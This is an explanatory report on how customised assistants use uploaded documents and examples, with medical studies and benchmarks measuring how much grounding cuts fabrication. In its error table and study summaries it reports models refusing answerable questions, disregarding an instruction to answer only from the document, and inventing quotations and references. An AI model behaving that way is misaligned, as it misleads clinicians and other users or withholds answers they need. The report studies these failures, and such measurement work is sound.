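# Factual reliability of customised LLM assistants that use uploaded documents and examples

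## What is a customised assistant, and what counts as a factual error in one?

A customised assistant is a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, set up for a particular use by adding instructions, examples or documents. Newsrooms, companies and clinics build them to answer questions about their own rules and records, usually without writing any code. Many builders hope the added material will stop the model from making things up. Judging whether it does requires knowing how the system uses that material and which answers count as errors.

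Suppose a clinic's nurses need quick answers from a 150-page guideline on high blood pressure. The clinic can write instructions, which are placed before every conversation and might tell the assistant to answer only from the guideline, name the section, and refer questions about pregnancy to a doctor. It can supply examples, such as a question about a starting dose with a two-line answer that ends in a section number. It can also upload the guideline itself. In a Custom GPT, a customised assistant that OpenAI has offered inside ChatGPT, instructions have their own field and uploaded files are called "knowledge". Examples have no field of their own. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises putting brief samples of acceptable and unacceptable output in the instructions and using uploaded files only for reference material.

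### How the added material reaches the model

Instructions, examples and documents all normally reach the model as text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a nurse types a question, the software combines the instructions, the examples, some or all of the guideline, the conversation so far and the question into one long text. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of that text. However, ChatGPT usually hands spreadsheets to a Python program, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, and current models can process images directly.

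None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model keeps everything it learned then. The clinic's assistant can therefore draw on both the guideline in the window and general medical knowledge from training, and the wording of an answer seldom shows which of them a sentence came from. An answer is closed-book if the model gives it with no document in the window, and grounded if the supplied documents support every claim in it.

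Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model. A developer trains it further on examples, which adjusts its weights, and the effect remains when the examples are no longer supplied. Researchers made BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, two early medical models, by fine-tuning on biomedical text, according to *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (2025), a systematic review of 70 studies by Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues. The review lists avoiding the cost of such retraining as an advantage of supplying documents when a question is asked.

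The clinic's text doesn't change the model's weights, but the provider may replace the model itself. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the Custom GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. The assistant can then give different answers after the switch, even with the same instructions and guideline.

A language model can produce fluent false statements because it learns which words tend to follow which, and a false sentence can fit those patterns as well as a true one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) attributes the problem to models' ability to follow common patterns without understanding what is true. Training also tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

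### Retrieval, step by step

Software can give a model a document by placing the whole file in the context window, or by searching the file for passages relevant to the question and inserting only those. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Amugongo and colleagues divide it into indexing, retrieval and generation, while the clinic's guideline passes through six smaller steps.

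The software first extracts plain text from the PDF, then cuts it into passages. OpenAI's published default settings for its file search tool, which developers use to build their own assistants, create passages of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, so each passage starts halfway through the one before. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 128,000 tokens hold roughly 200 pages, so the clinic's 150 pages come to about 96,000 tokens, or about 240 passages.

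A separate, smaller model, called an embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (256 in OpenAI's default settings). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The software stores these vectors in an index. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.

The fourth step is the search. The embedding model turns the nurse's question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. OpenAI's tool also rewrites the question to suit the search, splits a complicated question into several, looks for matching keywords as well as similar meanings, and ranks the results a second time to pick the most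 relevant.

In the fifth step, the software inserts the best passages into the context window beside the question, and in the sixth, the model writes its answer. If the software inserts ten passages, the model has at most 8,000 of the guideline's 96,000 tokens to work from, and the other eleven-twelfths of the document is unavailable to it for that answer.

Assistants of this kind have existed for some years. Amugongo and colleagues describe one that Ge and colleagues built for liver disease. It turned clinical guidelines into vectors, searched them for each question and passed the matching passages to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its answers were more specific than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

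When the whole file is in the window, no search step can miss the right page. But the file has to fit, and the model must find the page among everything else in the window. In July 2025, Hagar and colleagues nearly filled the one-million-token window of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving it 300 documents at once, about 923,000 tokens.

### What current products do with an uploaded file

ChatGPT combines the two methods, at least in ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version that OpenAI has described in detail. It puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text straight into the context window and also sends all of the text to a search index. The clinic's guideline would fit in full. If the clinic added four more guidelines of the same length, the software would divide 55,000 tokens evenly among the five documents, then divide another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. Each guideline would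 have 22,000 tokens in the window, or about 34 of its 150 pages, and the assistant could reach the rest only by searching. OpenAI warns that these details may change, and its description still refers to an older generation of models.

Users can upload more text than the model can read at once. A single text document can be up to 512 MB and 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, and a Custom GPT accepts up to 20 files. A ChatGPT project, which is a folder of chats with shared instructions and files, accepts up to 5, 25 or 40 files depending on the plan. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* adds that earlier chats in a project can also serve as context for new answers. A mistake in an earlier chat may therefore reappear in a new answer.

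OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create new ones, and the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, or February 11, 2027 for some workspaces. The change applies to every ChatGPT plan, though OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gives detailed dates only for Enterprise. OpenAI suggests replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps, so the same questions about reliability apply to them.

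Claude switches between the two methods. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, a Claude project keeps whole files in the context window until they approach the window's limit, then turns on RAG, which raises the capacity up to tenfold. The switch is automatic and appears as an indicator on the screen, but only paid plans have it. Anthropic states that answers are as good in either mode but offers no measurements. According to its *What are projects?*, the company is also moving some users to a new beta version in which each project is a single conversation with several tasks running in parallel.

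Google's NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own sources, was renamed Gemini Notebook on July 16, 2026. Woodward's announcement, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026), reports more than 30 million users. Google's *Chat in NotebookLM* describes a context window of one million tokens and a step that retrieves and ranks passages. The free plan allows 50 sources, each of up to 500,000 words or 200 MB.

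In each of these arrangements, some content never reaches the model. Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes from Google files, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may leave out images inside project files and GPT knowledge. If the clinic's guideline keeps its exceptions in footnotes or its dosing steps in a flowchart, the assistant may answer without them. OpenAI recommends uploading fewer, focused documents for higher accuracy, while Anthropic tells users to add all relevant files at the start because more context helps. Neither company gives figures to support its advice.

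### Kinds of error

An answer from the clinic's assistant can go wrong in at least seven ways. The guideline in these examples is fictional, but ramipril, a common blood pressure drug, does cause a dry cough in some patients.

| Kind of error | In the guideline | In the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A chapter on home monitoring that names no trials | "The Halvorsen trial of 2019 proved the value of home monitoring" (there was no such trial) |
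| Unsupported but true claim | The dose of ramipril, with nothing about coughing | The dose, and a remark that ramipril can cause a dry cough |
| Misread passage | A starting dose of 2.5 mg for patients over 80 and 5 mg for other adults | 5 mg for a patient aged 84 |
| Citation that does not support its claim | The target blood pressure, in section 5.1 | The right target, with a reference to section 4.2, which is about cuff sizes |
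| Harmful omission | Ramipril as a first choice, with a warning against it in pregnancy | Ramipril as a first choice, without the warning |
| Needless refusal | The same chapter on home monitoring | "I can find nothing on home monitoring" |
| Faithful answer from a wrong document | A target that a newer edition has since lowered | The old target, word for word |

An answer can be checked for whether the uploaded document supports it and for whether it is true. The remark about the cough is true, but the document doesn't support it. The answer giving the outdated target is fully supported, but a nurse who follows it will treat patients to the wrong target. A study that checks answers only against the documents will count the remark about the cough as an error and miss the outdated target. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for fabrications, for unsupported claims or for both, so two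 published hallucination rates may not be comparable.

Omissions and refusals are harder to classify, since every sentence in the answer may be true. An omission should count as a factual error when it would change what the reader does, as the missing pregnancy warning would. A refusal is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or replying that the documents do not contain the answer. Abstaining is right when the guideline does not cover the question. Otherwise, it wastes the nurse's time and may reduce trust in the tool, but it does not mislead anyone about a dose, so it is better to count it separately.

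In practice, some of these kinds of error are more common than others. In the summer of 2025, Hagar and colleagues uploaded up to 300 documents to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM and asked them reporting questions about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. One of the researchers then checked the answers sentence by sentence. The answers contained several fabricated quotations, but most errors involved no invented names or numbers. The tools added descriptions that the documents did not support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or presented a senator's opinion as fact. The description of the article may be true even though the documents do not support it. Presenting the opinion as fact is a misreading that a hurried reader would hardly notice, because the answer repeats the claim correctly and omits only who made it.

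### Three ways to count

Published rates also use different denominators. Suppose the clinic asks its assistant ten questions. The assistant answers seven correctly, makes errors in two answers, and abstains once. The nine answers contain 40 separate claims. Three of these are false, one in the first faulty answer and two in the second.

The rate is 2 in 10 (20%) per answer and 3 in 40 (7.5%) per claim. The remaining method covers only the questions that the model could not answer correctly, here the two wrong answers and the abstention, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. That rate is 2 in 3, or 67%.

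All three figures describe the same ten answers. The 67% measures a habit of guessing, and it can rise when the assistant becomes more useful. With the same two wrong answers, it would have risen to 100% if the assistant had answered the tenth question correctly instead of abstaining, and dropped to 40% if the assistant had answered only five correctly and abstained on three. The rate per answer is usually the most informative for a nurse who acts on whole answers, so from here on "error rate" without further qualification means the share of answers with at least one factual error.

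The choice matters with real data as well. Hagar and colleagues found errors in 12 of 40 answers, or 30%, and the rate was 40% for both Gemini and ChatGPT. (Their text gives Gemini 4 faulty answers out of 10 and ChatGPT 6 out of 15, but only ChatGPT gave ten answers, so they must have swapped the two counts.) However, Gemini's faulty answers had an average of four errors each, while ChatGPT's had 1.5. Across all answers, Gemini averaged 1.6 errors per answer and ChatGPT 0.6. The 40% rate alone hides this difference, though the sample is far too small to rank the two products.

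## How much do uploaded documents reduce fabrication?

To measure how much uploaded documents reduce fabrication, researchers have to question the same model with and without them and compare the answers. An error rate measured only with the documents in place, such as the 30% that Hagar and colleagues found, does not show how much they helped. Medical researchers have run several such comparisons since 2024. In the one that most resembles a Custom GPT with an uploaded file, the share of answers containing false or invented content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy has improved much less consistently, and some strong models have answered worse with retrieved passages than without them.

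### One guideline and five models

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) based *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* on the German guideline on mouth cancer, a 156-page PDF. Specialists wrote 50 questions about the guideline, and two reviewers took a reference answer to each from its text. Of these questions, 22 asked for facts, 17 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something, and the other 11 called for a clinical decision or described a patient.

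In autumn 2025, the team put the questions to a Custom GPT that had the guideline and to several systems that did not. Three surgeons gave the Custom GPT the highest marks for accuracy. But the systems ran on different models, so the guideline was only one possible reason. The team therefore added a paired experiment in July 2026, in which GPT-5 and four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each answered the questions with and without the guideline, under the same instructions. For the answers with the guideline, software cut it into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by meaning and by keyword, and gave the model the five best matches.

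Claude Sonnet 5 then marked the responses as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, but no information about which model had written the response or whether that model had the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and separately flagged hallucinations, defined as made-up specifics or claims that contradict the reference answer or established knowledge.

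| Model | Answers with a hallucination, out of 50 (without → with guideline) | Accuracy, 1 to 5 (without → with guideline) | Accuracy gain on 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32 → 2 | 3.52 → 4.38 | +1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 → 3 | 3.62 → 4.34 | +1.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 18 → 2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | +1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 14 → 2 | 4.18 → 4.48 | +0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 → 1 | 4.08 → 4.44 | +1.24 |

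With the guideline, the five models' answers containing a hallucination fell from 106 to 10 out of 250. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.47 to 0.80. Most of that gain came from the three models that scored lowest without the guideline. DeepSeek and GPT-5, which already scored above 4, gained 0.36 and 0.30, and chance could explain either gain.

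The team repeated the experiment with 25 new questions on the same guideline. The hallucination rate fell from 32% to 1%, and accuracy rose by 1.11 points. This time DeepSeek's accuracy rose as much as that of the weaker models, and GPT-5's gain was statistically significant. A strong model's accuracy gain therefore depends partly on the questions. On 20 questions about another guideline from the same specialty, the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 4%.

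GPT-5 with the team's own search software scored 4.48, and the Custom GPT, which also ran on GPT-5, scored 4.58. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the Custom GPT being up to 0.4 points better. OpenAI does not publish how a Custom GPT searches its files, so the similar scores are the best available reason to think that the paired results apply to Custom GPTs too.

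For DeepSeek only, the team also skipped the search and supplied the correct section of the guideline with each question. Accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96, and the judge found no hallucinations, though with only 50 answers the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The ordinary search had placed 92% of the relevant passages among its top five results, so missing passages are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The team attributes the remaining errors both to the search and to how the models used what it found.

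### Raters who recognised the guideline

Blinding, which keeps raters from knowing which system wrote each answer so that their expectations don't affect the scores, failed in both rounds. In the first round, the Custom GPT cited its source in 89% of answers and the other systems in 6% to 25%, which made it identifiable. For the paired round, the team deleted all citations and mentions of the guideline, but when the surgeons guessed whether each answer came from a model that had the guideline, they were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with 50% expected by chance.

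The surgeons' ratings show an accuracy gain of 0.61 points, almost the same as the judge's. But surgeons who expect the guideline to help may unintentionally rate answers that use it more generously, and the ratings can't separate this bias from real improvement. The Custom GPT's average score also rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which fits such a bias.

Vollmer and colleagues therefore put most weight on two figures that the software computed from its logs: the 92% for the search, and the share of citations that could be traced to the guideline text, which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. But neither figure counts errors. The 0% was certain in advance because a model without the guideline cannot cite passages from it, and a false claim can still have a traceable citation.

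The evidence on fabrication therefore comes from the judge's flags, and the judge is not fully independent either. The team validated it against the same surgeons who had recognised the guideline answers, so it may share their bias or have been influenced by the same cues. However, the judge compared each response with a written reference answer. LLM judges also tend to favour long answers, which would tend to count against the much shorter answers produced with the guideline. Bias alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 106 to 10.

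The fall is more certain than the two rates, 42% and 4%. In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers from Mistral, which had no guideline, and in 7.3% of those from the Custom GPT. The judge later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline. The paper treats the judge's figures as replacing the earlier ones and describes the two sets as not directly comparable. The experiment also favoured the guideline, since all the reference answers came from it. The instructions asked every model to give recommendation grades where possible, which encourages a model without the text to guess. An assistant that answers broader questions might make fewer such errors without documents, so there would be fewer to remove.

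### Real patients and a hospital's own document

Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested GPT-4o from May to July 2024 with patients awaiting hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The first twelve patients asked only a physician their questions, the next twelve asked ChatGPT, and the last twelve asked ChatGPT with a document the hospital had compiled on the operation and aftercare. In both ChatGPT groups, a physician typed in the questions, read the answers aloud and corrected any errors before the session ended.

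Physicians found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers (38%) produced without the document and 5 of 52 (10%) produced with it. They defined hallucinations as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and checked accuracy against national guidance and the hospital's procedures. One answer counted as a mild hallucination because it recommended sleeping with a pillow between the legs, which current surgical techniques have made unnecessary.

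The groups differed in more than the document. The patients were different people and asked different questions. The physician also told ChatGPT to draw only on the document, while the other group's ChatGPT had no comparable instruction. The answers with the document were also far shorter, averaging 91 words instead of 283.

Longer answers have more chances to be wrong. Without the document, 24 of 39 answers were free of hallucinations. If every word carried the same small risk, shortening answers from 283 words to 91 would raise the share without hallucinations to (24/39)^(91/283), or about 85%. Shorter answers alone could thus have reduced the hallucination rate from 38% to about 15%, which is most of the way to the 10% that the physicians found. The same calculation for Vollmer and colleagues, whose answers shrank from 484 words to 264, gives a smaller fall, from 42% to about 26%. The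 reduction in hallucinations also stayed almost the same when they adjusted statistically for length. Brevity may therefore explain much of the improvement in Berlin, but not most of the improvement on the cancer guideline.

When GPT-4o had the document, four of its five faulty answers were to questions that the document did not cover. It answered them despite the instruction. The physicians rated two of the five errors as alarming, meaning they could cause serious harm or strayed radically from the subject, compared with one of the 15 without the document. These counts are too small to show that the remaining errors are worse. The five faulty answers do suggest where errors remain, and the hospital used them to improve the document.

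The document also supplied facts that no model could have learned in training. Without the document, ChatGPT gave the length of a hospital stay as "3–7 days" on one occasion and "5–10 days" on another. With it, ChatGPT consistently gave the hospital's own figure of 4–7 days.

### How much accuracy improves

Most researchers have measured accuracy instead of fabrication. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval in biomedicine (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). This means that retrieval multiplies the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, by 1.35. If success means a correct answer, a model that is right 70% of the time without documents has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Retrieval would raise them to 3.15, which corresponds to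 being right 76% of the time. A model that starts at 50% would reach 57%.

On the same scale, the fall in hallucinations from 42% to 4% multiplies the odds of an answer without hallucinations by about 17. But the two ratios measure different things, and the pooled one may average out large differences between studies. In a 2026 scoping review of retrieval systems in health care, Wu found that varied evaluation methods limit comparison across studies.

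The individual studies show large gains for weak models and small ones for strong models. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and the other on narrowed neck arteries. Two specialists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered 17 questions correctly from memory and 49 with retrieval. Its wrong answers, a category that included dangerous advice and critical omissions, fell from 28 to 13. Another 23 of its answers with retrieval were inaccurate in ways unlikely to cause harm, so 36 of the 85 were still flawed. The researchers also tested three larger models with retrieval, and traced 40 of the 50 wrong answers from all four models to a search that had not found the necessary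 text.

In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, 14 in all. Each model answered 449 multiple-choice questions of the kind American cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam, with and without retrieval from 123 guideline and textbook documents. Every model did better with retrieval, nine of them by more than chance would explain.

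| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% |

The gains of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 could be due to chance. Part of Llama's gain had little to do with cardiology. Without documents, this small model tended to choose option A, and retrieval corrected this bias. Model size also mattered in rheumatology, where *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports that small models benefited most consistently, while larger ones started with higher scores and gained less.

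Multiple-choice exam questions can't show whether documents reduce fabrication, because the model only has to choose an answer and can choose the right one for an invented reason.

A strong model can still gain a lot from a document that contains information it has never seen. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in April 2024, days after the World Health Organization had published new guidance on chronic hepatitis B. The researchers wrote five cases for which the advice had changed. One patient had raised liver values and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood, which called for treatment under the new threshold of 2,000 but not under the old one of 20,000. Seven physicians judged whether GPT-4's advice agreed with the new guidance. Agreement rose from 51% (18 of 35 judgements)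 to 91% (32 of 35) when the researchers attached the guidance.

Without the attachment, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 guidance. Its score for avoiding nonsensical statements and similar errors was already 2.60 out of 3, and rose to 2.91 with the attachment. The main problem was outdated knowledge, which the document corrected. The researchers chose only cases in which the old advice was wrong, so the 40-point gain shows how much a document can help when the facts have changed. Most questions to an assistant will leave less room for improvement. GPT-4 also answered first without the attachment and then with it in the same chat, so it may have benefited from a second attempt.

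Documents also help models summarise specific research. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Models did consistently better with retrieved material than from memory, while fine-tuning on medical text added little.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that retrieval can also reduce accuracy. They took 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and had GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B answer each one with and without 16 passages from a broad medical collection. Medical experts checked the answers statement by statement. With the passages, the share of factual answers fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

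Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained information that the question required, and for 31% of the questions, none did. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, but the study did not examine which doses are safe.

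Retrieval also led the models to leave things out. The experts had listed the essential facts for each question. When the search found no support for one of these facts, Llama included it 46.7% of the time without retrieval and only 39.4% of the time with it. Apparently the model kept to the retrieved passages and left out facts it would otherwise have included.

The passages also did not stop the models from inventing references. About a third of Llama's references matched none of the passages it had received, and when the researchers checked a sample of these, they could not verify the existence of 77%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 11% and 13%.

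A difference of 12 answers in 200 is small, especially since the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual. Tests of newer models used far more questions. Retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on 2,374 questions from five medical tests, and by 5.0 points on 1,278 published clinical cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Kim and colleagues then improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, which recovered most of the loss. GPT-5.4 still scored 1 point lower than with no passages, a difference that could be due to chance.

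Hallucinations nearly disappeared on the cancer guideline under very different conditions, so these results do not contradict that finding. For the guideline, the specialists had written questions to fit the document, and the search nearly always found the right passage. In the experiments with GPT-5.4, the questions were general, the collection was broad, and the model had probably already learned most of the relevant medicine. A clinic that uploads one guideline and asks about its contents is closer to the cancer guideline case, while one that uploads a whole library and asks about anything is closer to the GPT-5.4 experiments. Kim and colleagues point out that common tests rarely cover the material for which retrieval should help most, such as new guidelines, local protocols and patients' records.

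All of these comparisons come from medicine, and mostly from guidelines and exam questions. Guidelines are organised into explicit recommendations, which makes them comparatively easy to search and check. Contracts, meeting notes or a newspaper's archive may be harder to search, but they also contain more information that is missing from a model's training data, so uploading them could reduce fabrication by less or more than these comparisons suggest.

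### Why fabrication can fall more than accuracy rises

With the cancer guideline in GPT-5's context window, the number of answers containing a hallucination fell from 14 to 2, but accuracy rose by only 0.30 points. The two scores depend on different parts of an answer.

Suppose a nurse at the clinic asks how to start an 84-year-old on ramipril. Without the guideline, a strong model may give the right dose and warnings but tell the nurse to recheck the patient's potassium after three days instead of the guideline's two weeks. A judge using the same scale would probably score this answer 4 out of 5, for "mostly correct with minor errors", and flag a hallucination. With the guideline, the model copies the correct interval, and the answer gets a 5 and no flag. The accuracy score rises by only one point, even though the guideline has removed the answer's only error.

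If that happened in 12 of 50 answers, the hallucination rate would fall by 24 percentage points and the average accuracy would rise by 12/50, or 0.24 points. For GPT-5, the hallucination rate actually fell by 24 percentage points and the average accuracy rose by 0.30 points. A large fall in one measure and a small rise in the other can therefore describe the same improvement, although the match doesn't prove that the errors were of this kind.

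A weak model more often gets the main recommendation wrong as well as the details. The document then corrects both, so both scores improve a great deal. A strong model that starts at 4.18 can gain at most 0.82 points, and Vollmer and colleagues warn that this limit may account for part of the difference in improvement between strong and weak models.

The choice of test therefore matters when building an assistant on a current model. A test that grades only the main point of each answer could show almost no benefit from uploading the guideline, even if the guideline had removed most of the invented details. Checking each dose, date, threshold and quotation would reveal that improvement, as well as any new errors that irrelevant passages had introduced into answers the model would have got right by itself.

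## How often do current models go beyond a document they have been given?

The medical comparisons tested a few models on a few documents. Public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, cover many more models, and their results vary widely. In one test from August 2026, the two best models invented answers to no more than 2% of questions about something missing from a long document. In a test of long answers, where a single unsupported claim counts as a failure, the leading model in March 2026 failed about a quarter of the time. These results can both be right because the tests involve different tasks and count different things.

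### Summaries of a single article

Vectara, a company that sells question-answering software to businesses, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, because the top models' scores on the original 1,000 articles had become too similar to tell apart. The new articles cover ten subjects, including medicine, law and sport. About half are complex, such as an extract from a computer chip's reference manual.

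Each model receives one article at a time and must summarise it in no more than a fifth of its length. It must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and it may reply that it is unable to summarise the text. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A true remark that the article does not support can therefore count against a model. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately.

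At the relaunch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Several of the most capable models of the time had much higher rates. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They may draw more conclusions from an article than a bare summary allows, though the leaderboard does not test that explanation. Rates were also higher for long and complex articles, and varied by subject.

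Vectara has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates because it sells both HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, which it promotes at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. Outsiders can't check the detector's decisions against the articles, which are not public. However, Vectara gains nothing obvious from placing one company's model above another's, so the ranking deserves more trust than the rates themselves. Its researchers have also acknowledged the limitations of current detectors and, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduced an alternative called FaithJudge, an LLM judge that uses examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

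### Long answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests something closer to what a customised assistant does. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. There are 860 public prompts and 859 private ones, according to The Decoder. The requests are for explanations, summaries or rewritten versions of material from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so failures are usually not due to the difficulty of the task.

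*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which kept the prompts but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each read every response. A response fails if any claim that needs support from the document lacks it, or if the response is too vague to meet the request. Without the vagueness rule, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

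The same paper reports a closed-book test, in which models answered difficult factual questions without documents or a search engine. Here are the results for eight of the 15 models:

| Model | Passed with a document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
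| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Being able to answer more questions from memory did not make a model better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 5 points lower on the document tasks, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered less than half as many questions from memory as Gemini 3 Pro but did equally well on the document tasks.

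Newer models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, so a provider that automatically moved an assistant from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have raised the assistant's failure rate on this test from 30% to 50%. GPT-5.2 reversed the loss and led the FACTS Grounding table in March 2026 with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The judges are a weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts can be reconstructed from the published precision and recall. People considered 68 of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of them and GPT-5 caught 46. But Gemini also rejected 42 of the 252 responses that people had accepted, and GPT-5 rejected 69. Most of the responses each judge rejected were therefore ones that people considered fully grounded.

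Before any deduction for vague answers, the two judges would pass an average of 70% of these responses, compared with 79% for the human raters. The leaderboard's failure rates may therefore be several points too high, although the judges' mistakes may differ between models.

Language models also tend to favour their own output, and the judges come from Google and OpenAI, whose models took the first four places. Using two judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias can't explain the whole ranking, though, because OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came last. Google also owns Kaggle, which holds the private prompts and tests the models under an arrangement announced with the new suite (Google DeepMind, 2025).

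### Questions about things that are not there

A nurse might ask the clinic's assistant what the Halvorsen trial found, although the guideline mentions no such trial and none exists. The assistant should say so. Testing a model only on summaries and on requests that the document can satisfy doesn't measure how often it would invent a result instead.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used a method called RIKER to measure how often models go beyond the documents they are given. Software fills a database with made-up people, organisations and facts, then inserts them into document templates. It generates questions from the same database, so it can mark responses against known answers without a human or an LLM judge. Some questions have an answer in the documents. Others, called probes, concern something that appears nowhere in the documents or a detail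 that a particular document omits. If a probe concerns a person who appears nowhere in the documents, any specific answer must be a fabrication.

Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models with 32,000 tokens of documents in the context window, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. These amounts are about 50, 200 and 310 pages by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The table gives the share of probes to which a model fabricated an answer, at the temperature with the lowest rate.

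| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

Even when given only 50 pages, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. The choice of model affected the fabrication rate far more than the temperature did. Setting the temperature to zero, which is common advice for factual work, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of the combinations tested.

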